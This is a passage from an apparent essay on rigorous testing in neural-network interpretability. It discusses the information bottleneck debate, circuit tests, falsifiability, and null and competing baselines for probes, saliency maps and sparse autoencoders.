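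A tanh network whose weights grow during training should therefore show a rise and then a fall even if the theory is wrong. This means that q in Bayes' rule was high for the original plots, though nobody could have known this before Saxe and colleagues described the rival explanation.

They also checked the result with two other estimators and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ReLU networks again did not compress. The results for the tanh network trained on MNIST are reported inconsistently, because the main text describes compression but the plot's caption describes none outside the final layer.

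"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" tested the claim that networks generalize well because they compress information about their inputs. It looked for networks that did one without the other, and found every combination. Tanh networks compressed and generalized well when they had enough data, but with 30% of the data they compressed and overfitted. ReLU networks generalized without compressing. The paper also tested networks with no activation function, because their information can be calculated exactly once some noise is assumed. One of these generalized and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed.

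The third claim, that randomness in training causes compression, faced the most severe test. Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness by training networks on the whole dataset at every step. If the claim were right, these networks should not have compressed, but the tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with randomness. The choice of estimator can't explain this result, because Saxe and colleagues used the same one in both cases.

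Saxe and colleagues found that part of the idea held in a different form. In a task they built with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, the network lost information about the irrelevant ones. But this happened while it was learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input did not fall.

### A dispute about the measuring instrument

According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review, on the public forum OpenReview, that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They also presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried further estimators and still found no compression. Another group then built a new estimator, applied it to the disputed ReLU case, and found both phases.

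The reply reasonably blamed an auxiliary assumption, but the same doubt applied to the original plots, which also relied on binning. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of two neurons can show at most 2 × log₂(30), or about 9.8 bits. With 100 bins per neuron, the limit is above 13 bits, more than the 12 bits in the inputs. The number of bins can therefore determine whether information appears to be lost.

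Both sides wanted to estimate the mutual information between input and activation, which is uninformative in an ordinary network. If the inputs are continuous and the network adds no noise, it is generally infinite. With a finite list of inputs and an invertible activation function such as tanh, it is almost always at its maximum, because any two inputs give at least slightly different activations. Binning produces a more interesting number, but the network itself doesn't use bins. In a 2019 update of their paper, Saxe and colleagues concluded that the original claims reflected the assumptions needed to get a finite number.

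Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by adding noise to the neurons during training and use, so that the information is finite and describes something the network computes with. They did find compression, and explained it geometrically as clustering, in which activations for similar inputs, often those with the same label, move close together until the noise blurs them. Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks differ too much from ordinary ones to settle what happens in ordinary networks.

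Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit activations, so that each neuron can take at most 256 values and the information can be calculated exactly. All layers went through a fitting phase, and the output layer compressed in every experiment. Only the last hidden layer compressed in tanh networks, and no hidden layer did in ReLU networks. Networks with many neurons in each layer were too expressive to lose any information, even at this low precision. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the original results were not an artifact of binning, and that the critics were right that some networks have no compression phase.

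This experiment is more convincing than trying more estimators because it removes the assumption that each side had blamed for the other's results. The network has to compute with the rounded values, so rounding removes information from the network itself. A skeptic could otherwise object that the experiment only moves the bins from the analysis into the network.

### Where the theory stands now

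The literature has not come to agree on either side's original account. Bernhard Geiger's review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) collected the experiments, and Lorenzen and colleagues list its findings: six studies had observed a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the six studies that had not observed compression, which examined infinitely wide networks.

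The choice of tanh or ReLU also doesn't determine by itself whether a network compresses. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found compression with ReLU on tasks that mix relevant and irrelevant information, and a later study that found both phases in VGG16, an image classifier.

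The claimed link between compression and generalization has held up less well than the phases. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review by Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, calls results on compression in supervised learning inconsistent. It cites one study in which more compression in the final layer went with better accuracy on new data, and another in which linear networks generalized without compressing. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) judges many earlier analyses unreliable, re-examines the question in networks for which the calculation is sound, and concludes that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalization. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) says that this ambiguity undermines the principle as a causal explanation, but credits it with connecting machine learning to information theory.

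So the theory failed as a general account of why deep networks work, although some networks do compress under conditions that researchers can partly specify. The framework is still in use, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of language models. That paper also describes the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, but they were trained on an artificial task with 4,096 inputs. The error makes the original evidence seem broader than it was.

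### Testing a circuit

Claims about circuits are narrower, but they have the same problem. Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it, but they have often used a very similar score to choose its parts, so a good result partly reflects how they chose them. The score can also change with the ablation method.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes the check harder to pass. The researcher writes down which parts of the network matter and what each one computes. If this account is right, certain swaps of activations should make no difference. For example, if a head in GPT-2 small only detects which name occurs twice, the researcher could replace its activation on the sentence about Mary and John with its activation on any other sentence in which "John" occurs twice. A part with no role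 in the circuit could take its activation from any sentence. The researcher makes all the permitted swaps together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

In causal scrubbing, a specific hypothesis permits many swaps and can fail in many ways. The hypothesis that every detail of every part matters permits no swaps, so it always gets a perfect score. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the researcher could replace under the hypothesis. A false hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel out.

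*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024), proposes statistical tests for the properties a circuit should ideally have. The strict tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminates all trace of the behavior, and whether every connection in it is needed. More lenient tests compare the circuit with randomly chosen ones. The paper applies the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which programmers had built into a model by hand, matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

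The synthetic circuits show that a real circuit can pass the tests. Without them, a defender could have said that the tests were impossibly strict. The mixed results for the other circuits are not a simple refutation, because a circuit that reproduces 95% of a behavior still differs from the full model, and a strict test with enough data will detect the difference. Whether 95% is good enough depends on what the circuit is for, and it is best to decide that before seeing the score.

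### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), Jordan McCann tried to make a complete account of a small network falsifiable. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, and set four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The account was the trained network itself, rewritten in a simpler form with a role assigned to each part. McCann compared this rewritten version with the original and with four networks trained from other random seeds.

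| Measure | Threshold | Same network | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Largest average squared error in the weights, after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

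The three passes in the "same network" column are worthless as evidence, as McCann acknowledges. The error in the weights is zero because the account has the network's own weights. The two correlations are nearly perfect because the predictions equal the measurements by a mathematical identity. In each case q is 1, and fixing the threshold in advance doesn't help because no result could have missed it. The behavioral test could have failed, and it did, at 1.74 times the limit.

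The comparison across seeds was a real test. Three of the four networks passed on behavior, but all four failed on weights and on predicted effects, so the account of one network's mechanism did not carry over to another that did the same task. (In this comparison, the last two rows are a single measurement, as McCann also points out.) McCann then tested the conjecture that a better search, aligning weights and activations together, would bring the weight error under the threshold. The error stayed above it for every pair and setting, and the lowest error was about 280 times the threshold.

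These failures led McCann to hypothesize that networks trained from different seeds have the same activations up to a rotation. McCann came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but then tested it on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the others' activations worse than a constant guess would. With a rotation fitted to one batch of text, it captured between 85% and 99% of their variation.

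This test may be less severe than it looks. On the bracket network, the same sparse autoencoders captured 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with matching averages and correlations, compared with 98% to 99% for the rotated activations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the networks share features. A more demanding test checked whether individual features become active on the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, and McCann accepts that rotation is only part of the explanation.

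McCann identifies only a change to the training penalty as a deviation from the plan, but also describes using a tenth of the intended samples and replacing the method for predicting patching effects. The planned method had done badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five networks, and its replacement can't fail. A public, dated plan would make such changes easier to judge. Researchers have since used preregistered tests in the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis.

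### The argument for falsifiable interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that could be proved false. They particularly blame attractive visualizations, which make people feel that they understand a network whether or not the images are accurate.

Their clearest case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network. The maps looked right because people find edges informative. Researchers could easily have run this control before using saliency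 maps on medical images.

Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that finding neurons that respond to one class of image, such as cats, doesn't show that a network needs them. When they penalized this selectivity during training, performance mostly held up and sometimes improved.

Researchers can strengthen a hypothesis one step at a time. The claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation of" how networks function is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, since some would probably exist even if the theory were false. A better version predicts that ablating these neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and compares this with a rival prediction that removing a direction spread over many neurons will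 do more damage. Each step makes the prediction less likely to come true if the theory is false.

The argument still mostly holds. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that newer work based on interventions comes closer to this standard. But they also say that many interventions affect several behaviors at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one, so it is unclear what would count as a refutation.

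### The case for broad theories

Falsifiability favors large claims, so following Leavitt and Morcos's advice doesn't require researchers to stick to small ones. Karl Popper held that a theory has more content the more observations it rules out. The claim that deep networks compress rules out a failure to compress in every deep network, including those that nobody has trained yet, while the claim that a particular tanh network compresses rules it out only in that network. Saxe and colleagues could test the information bottleneck theory with a new activation function only because the theory was supposed to cover networks that used it.

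Broad theories also explain more. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) drew on several schools in the philosophy of science to propose a framework for interpretability based on explanatory virtues, the qualities that make an explanation good. Accuracy is one of several virtues, and they recommend more work on unifying explanations and on universal principles for neural networks. Many separate circuit diagrams could all be accurate without helping researchers predict what they will find in the next model. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging from simplified networks that can be solved exactly and from regularities that hold across many real networks.

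A claim about all networks can't be more probable than the same claim about one of them, so it should start with a lower prior. If the prior is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the severe test from the start of this section raises belief only to about 0.27. A sweeping theory therefore needs several severe tests, preferably on networks that differ from each other.

Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, argued that young research programs also need time. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample, and a strict falsificationist would have dropped the idea. About a century later, scientists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Researchers who gave up on a theory of neural networks after its first failed prediction could make the same mistake,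 especially while their measurements are as unreliable as the early estimates of mutual information.

But anyone can defend a failing theory this way, and most failing theories, unlike Prout's, don't turn out to be largely right. The defense justifies continuing to work on an idea, but not telling other people to rely on it.

### Refinement and rescue

Lakatos called a research program progressive if its revisions make new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if each revision only accommodates the last failure. Isotopes passed this test because chemists could separate and weigh them. McCann's rotation hypothesis is a smaller example of a revision that could be tested in new ways, and the results were mixed.

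Openly narrowing a theory's scope is another sign of refinement. The claim "networks with saturating activation functions compress" is narrower than the original, and researchers could still refute it. If it means all such networks, the image networks with tanh seem to refute it already. Defenders who keep the broad wording and call each counterexample a special case are rescuing the theory rather than refining it.

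Defenders of a theory should also apply the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results. Someone who rejects binning when a ReLU network fails to compress should doubt binned plots that show a tanh network compressing. Choosing a new estimator is reasonable if there is a reason to trust it other than that it shows compression, such as a correct result on a case with a known answer.

The last check is whether the revised theory still explains what made the original interesting. Compression mattered because it was supposed to explain generalization. A theory that keeps the compression phase but no longer links it to generalization has lost most of its value, even if every remaining statement is true.

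*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) is a borderline case. It redefines the central quantity using synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have together rather than one by one. With this definition, compression phases appear in many settings where the standard theory finds none. That alone is weak evidence, because researchers looking for a better definition would probably have rejected one that made the phases disappear. The revision would clearly be a refinement if someone fixed the new definition, used it to predict which of a set of unfamiliar networks will generalize best, and found that its predictions were right more often than those of a simpler measure.

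## Baselines: comparing with chance and with simpler methods

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each cube separately. If a researcher tests 8,000 cubes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about eight will look active by chance, even in a dead brain.

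In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same problem, with deeper causes. They gave BERT, an older language model from Google, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations predicted more accurately than chance whether a review was positive, although the network was untrained.

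The random BERT provides a null baseline, the score the same method gives where the claimed structure is absent. This helps show whether the method has found anything real. A competing baseline is the score of a simpler method or explanation on the same task, and it helps show whether the proposed method or theory is needed. Suppose a probe detects "Texas" with 95% accuracy in a trained network and 60% in a random one. The probe has beaten its null baseline. If searching the prompt for the names of Texan cities scores 96%, the probe has still found something real, but it isn't needed to detect Texas.

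Méloux and colleagues turn the null baseline into a statistical test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B randomized networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

One test compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 randomized copies of it. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model in the middle layers, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison with guessing had suggested. The test was not very sensitive, though, because with 20 copies p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single random copy that matches the trained model raises it to 0.095. The trained model's advantage on sentiment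 also grew in later layers, so the result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

The best-known null baselines in the field come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and colleagues. In one test, they randomized a network's weights layer by layer, from the output back toward the input, and compared the maps after each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, so that a dog might be labeled "truck", and trained a network until it had memorized them. A map that shows how a network recognizes dogs should look different for a network that never learned what dogs have in common. Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel affects the output, passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed, even though its maps are sharper and more attractive.

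Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) later showed two problems with these checks. A map of pure noise passes easily, because it changes whenever the model does. Also, randomizing only the upper layers leaves the strongest activations from the lower layers in place. These probably still contribute most to the output, so an accurate map should change only partly. The null baseline therefore keeps some of the structure it was supposed to remove, and the check penalizes accurate maps.

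For probes the worry is different, because a probe is itself trained and may learn the task on its own. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might always belong to class 7. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

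selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. Small neural-network probes predicted parts of speech accurately but also did well on the control task, so their accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were about as accurate on the real task and much more selective. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers, since probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but considerably less selective.

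Researchers have since developed other ways to account for a probe's capacity, such as measuring how much data it needs as well as how accurate it becomes. But a control task can't catch every false conclusion. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), cited by Méloux and colleagues, found that probes can detect properties that come with the initial word embeddings, even when the network never uses those properties. Because the properties are present in the activations, a probe for them can be perfectly selective.

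### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Researchers who claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover a model's true features usually support the claim by showing that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately and that its directions have clear descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these results depend on the model having learned anything.

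They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. A third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also used the trained model but gave each token, such as "Dallas", new random numbers every time it occurred.

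For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen directions based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In small models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

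The features behind these similar scores differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the randomized models it stayed low, so most directions responded to only one token or a few. A description like "active on the word *Dallas*" is easy to get right, and the average score counts it as much as a description of an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

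*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measures for SAEs, repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Automated interpretability scores were again only slightly higher for the trained model. Measures that use labeled concepts separated the trained model from the random one much better. One of them, sparse probing, picks the direction that best predicts a labeled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. Another starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researcher removes the directions for gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. On the random model, the SAE did about as well as, or worse than, reading single numbers from the activation.

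The random model did better on a third measure, which removes the directions for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because classifiers on a random model start from a lower accuracy. The warning is fair, but by their own account it applies equally to the test with professors and nurses, on which the trained model did better.

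The reply shows that some measures are sensitive to what a model has learned. It doesn't show that the SAE found the model's own features, because a trained model has more for any method to find. An ordinary probe that used the whole activation was also more accurate on the trained model (94% compared with 84%). To test the SAE itself, a researcher has to keep the trained model and randomize the SAE.

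### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), after a test on artificial data. For that test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and called these the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active directions, and counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

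When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active on every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another SAE recovered just 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

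The low recovery is less surprising given that nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rare features. Missing those features is still a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features, especially for safety, where the rare ones may matter most. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones.

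Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each direction is on a given input, and a decoder, which holds the directions themselves. They built three null baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each one becomes active.
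- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each direction are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

Every version was trained on the same 500 million tokens. The following scores are for one kind of SAE with 73,728 directions, at layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

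| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one direction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The main comparisons are 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. If random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, an SAE that has not found the true features still has a high probability q of scoring well. These measures are then an easy test, in the sense of the previous section.

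The probing result supports this conclusion best. Guessing scores 0.50. The trained SAE improved on that by 0.22, and the frozen decoder improved on it by 0.19. Among so many random directions, at least one will probably correlate with a concept such as a profession. The directions were not entirely arbitrary, though, because the researchers drew them with the same correlations between dimensions as real activations. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space scored 0.67.

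The editing result is weaker evidence than it appears. In this test, the researcher transfers some of the SAE's values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that, and only the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE.

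The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any other direction that training favors. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can align with a real feature about 30 times better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good description or a successful edit. When they raised the required cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. A high score evidently doesn't require precise directions, but this baseline can learn too much to show that a high score requires no learning.

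Results for other models and layers are mixed. At a later layer of Gemma and in the middle of Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, had an editing score between 0.48 and 0.53, which mostly shows that none of them edited much. Over all models and layers, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs, and their results support that narrower conclusion.

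### Checking the descriptions

Automated interpretability scores depend on how the test is built, whatever the researcher randomizes. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model gets a description and 100 passages, half of which activate the direction, and has to identify that half. Suppose a direction is active only on passages about baseball, which are 0.1% of all passages, and its description is "sports", which fits 1%. On average, fewer than one of the 50 passages that don't activate the direction will be about sports. The description therefore scores above 99%, even though the direction is inactive on nine out of ten sports passages.

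In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng propose two checks for this kind of error. They remove many of the correct concept labels, or add many wrong ones, and see whether the score falls. Many common measures fail at least one of these checks. In the baseball example, a researcher could similarly replace "baseball" with "sports" and see whether the score noticeably drops.

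This null baseline tests the measure before anyone applies it to a theory. If a measure gives the same score to a description and a badly damaged version of it, we can't conclude much from using it to compare trained and random networks. Equal scores for the two networks might mean that their features are equally clear, or that the measure doesn't distinguish clear features from vague ones.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and counting words

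Even if an SAE beats a random dictionary, a simpler method might work just as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at steering a model toward a concept and at detecting the concept in text.

For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the user's instruction, and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

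score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, while a zero on any one rating makes the overall score zero. That is sensible because a model that repeats "baseball" endlessly has included the concept but is useless. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, compared with 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, and 0.165 for SAEs.

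For detection, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. SAEs scored 0.695, while a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. Much of the gap came from choosing the wrong SAE direction. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to pick the direction for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917. They acknowledge that poor labels may have lowered SAE scores. But the better score only about matches word counting, so it is little evidence that the SAE detected anything beyond which words the text contains.

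These results don't count against the linear representation hypothesis. One of the best detectors was a single direction, calculated by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. So another linear method, which used labeled examples, outperformed the SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They matched SAE directions in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They screened out directions that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also chose a steering strength for each direction, whereas by their account AxBench had used one strength for all directions. On several forums, SAE steering then performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but it still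 did not match prompting.

The improvement is real, but its size is hard to judge. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, perhaps because tags are simpler than the earlier labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the matches that suited the SAE best. This is legitimate for showing that good directions exist, but a user who needs a particular concept can't choose a different one because it suits the SAE better.

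Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's checks make it unlikely that easier concepts explain everything. With the new labels, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas prompting had been far ahead with the old ones. The directions they selected also steered better than randomly chosen ones, even when both kept their original labels. The screening step, meant to pick directions that affect the output, made only a modest difference. Directions that merely correlated with a tag usually also caused the model to write about it. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, and it is good evidence that the labels were right.

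They also object that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. Someone who recommends SAEs as a practical way to control a model's output has to compare them with prompting, since a user would otherwise just write a prompt. Steering with a random direction is a better comparison for the claim that a direction represents baseball, because that claim can be true even if there are better ways to make a model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

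### Real structure in a random network

A dead salmon has no thoughts about photographs, but a random network may have real features. Suppose that an input x is a weighted sum of feature directions plus some noise. Heap and colleagues write this as x = Dz + noise, where D contains the directions and z is a long list that is mostly zeros and records which features are present. A layer of random weights W turns this into

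Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The list z is unchanged, but the features' directions are now WD instead of D. An SAE trained on the output could correctly identify these features.

A real transformer with random weights also applies non-linear steps, but the same idea partly carries over. Each token always starts as the same list of numbers, so a direction that detects "Dallas" in a random network detects something real. This also helps explain how a probe on a random model reached 84% in the SAEBench comparison, because many labels, such as the language of a text, are easy to predict from its words.

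Heap and colleagues also found some support for another explanation, that the random network itself creates sparse structure. In their small simulations, SAEs described the outputs of random networks almost as compactly when the inputs were pure noise as when the inputs had real features. Such structure would have no meaning, and the researchers leave open which explanation matters more in language models. Inherited structure does seem important, because descriptions scored near chance in the control that removed it by giving each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

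The balance probably also depends on the data. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a rare word often carries a concept by itself, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare.

A random network is the right null baseline for the claim that a model learned its interpretable features, but not for the claim that its activations contain such features, because a random network's activations contain some too. A defender of SAEs can accept every result in Heap and colleagues' paper and reply that the method accurately described a simple network. But the defender then gives up the claim that a high score shows what the model learned in training, which is what most people who use SAEs want to know.

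Choosing a random baseline is harder for place names, because their trained embeddings already carry some information about location. Méloux and colleagues probed a Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, and compared it with versions that kept the trained embeddings but had randomized layers. By the final layers, the trained model did significantly better, which supports the claim that the layers add geographical information. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, they might have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

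A feature can be real or useful even if it only ties with the null baseline. For example, a monitor that detects requests about explosives may work just as well on a random network, because the word "explosive" is enough to identify them. The monitor still works, but its developer should compare it with a keyword filter, which is a competing baseline, and test it on requests that avoid the obvious words.

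### Choosing a null for a claim

A good null baseline removes the structure that a claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce a high score. The right baseline therefore depends on how the claim is worded.

| Claim | Suitable null baseline |
|---|---|
| The activations contain structure that people can describe | The trained network with new random embeddings for each occurrence of a token |
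| The network learned this structure | The same architecture with random weights |
| The layers add something to the embeddings | Random layers with the trained embeddings |
| The SAE's directions are the model's own features | An SAE with random directions on the same trained model |
| The probe reads a property and doesn't just memorize words | A control task with a random label for each word |

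Small details of a baseline can change the result. Heap and colleagues found that random networks resembled trained networks more closely when their weights matched the trained weights in size than when they came from before training, probably because training also changes the size of the weights. Someone who compared the trained model only with its starting point might attribute a difference in weight size to the model's features. Matching the size makes the baseline harder to beat, so beating it is stronger evidence. For scores that compare two networks, researchers can create a baseline by shuffling which inputs correspond, provided they preserve whatever else affects the score.

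The null baseline has to go through the same selection as the real result. If a researcher searches 73,728 directions for the one that best predicts "nurse", the fair comparison is with the best of 73,728 random directions, not with a single random one. The same applies when the researcher picks the best layer or steering strength. Several random baselines are better than one, because a single baseline doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance.

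A simpler method used as a competing baseline should have the same information as the method under test. If the claim is only that SAEs are useful when nobody has labels, an SAE trained without labels can lose to a probe that had hundreds of labeled examples without undermining the claim. Once researchers use labels to choose the SAE's directions, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, they should give the same labels to the probe and to LoRA.

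## Sensitivity to measurement settings

To test whether two networks represent their inputs alike, a researcher has to choose a similarity metric, a set of inputs, the layers to compare and a cutoff for a high score. These measurement settings can create an apparent effect or hide a real one without changing the networks. A metric that compares activations number by number would have missed most of the similarity between McCann's networks, which only appeared after a rotation. A small set of inputs can make two networks look alike because it leaves out inputs they represent differently. Searching many layers for the best match raises the best score even if no layer really matches. If a feature counts as recovered only at a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more, a method that reaches 0.79 on every feature will be reported as recovering none of them.

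In the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis, for example, several groups measured many of the same networks, often on the same 1,024 images, and reached different conclusions.

### Ten neighbors among 1,024 images

To test whether networks are converging on a shared model of reality, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models. For each image they listed the 10 other images with the most similar activations. For its caption they listed the 10 other captions with the most similar activations. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs:

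overlap = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here k is the length of the lists, and N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the lists for pair i. If the lists for a photograph of a lighthouse share two of their ten entries, that photograph scores 0.2. Language models that predicted text better tended to overlap more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that means poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

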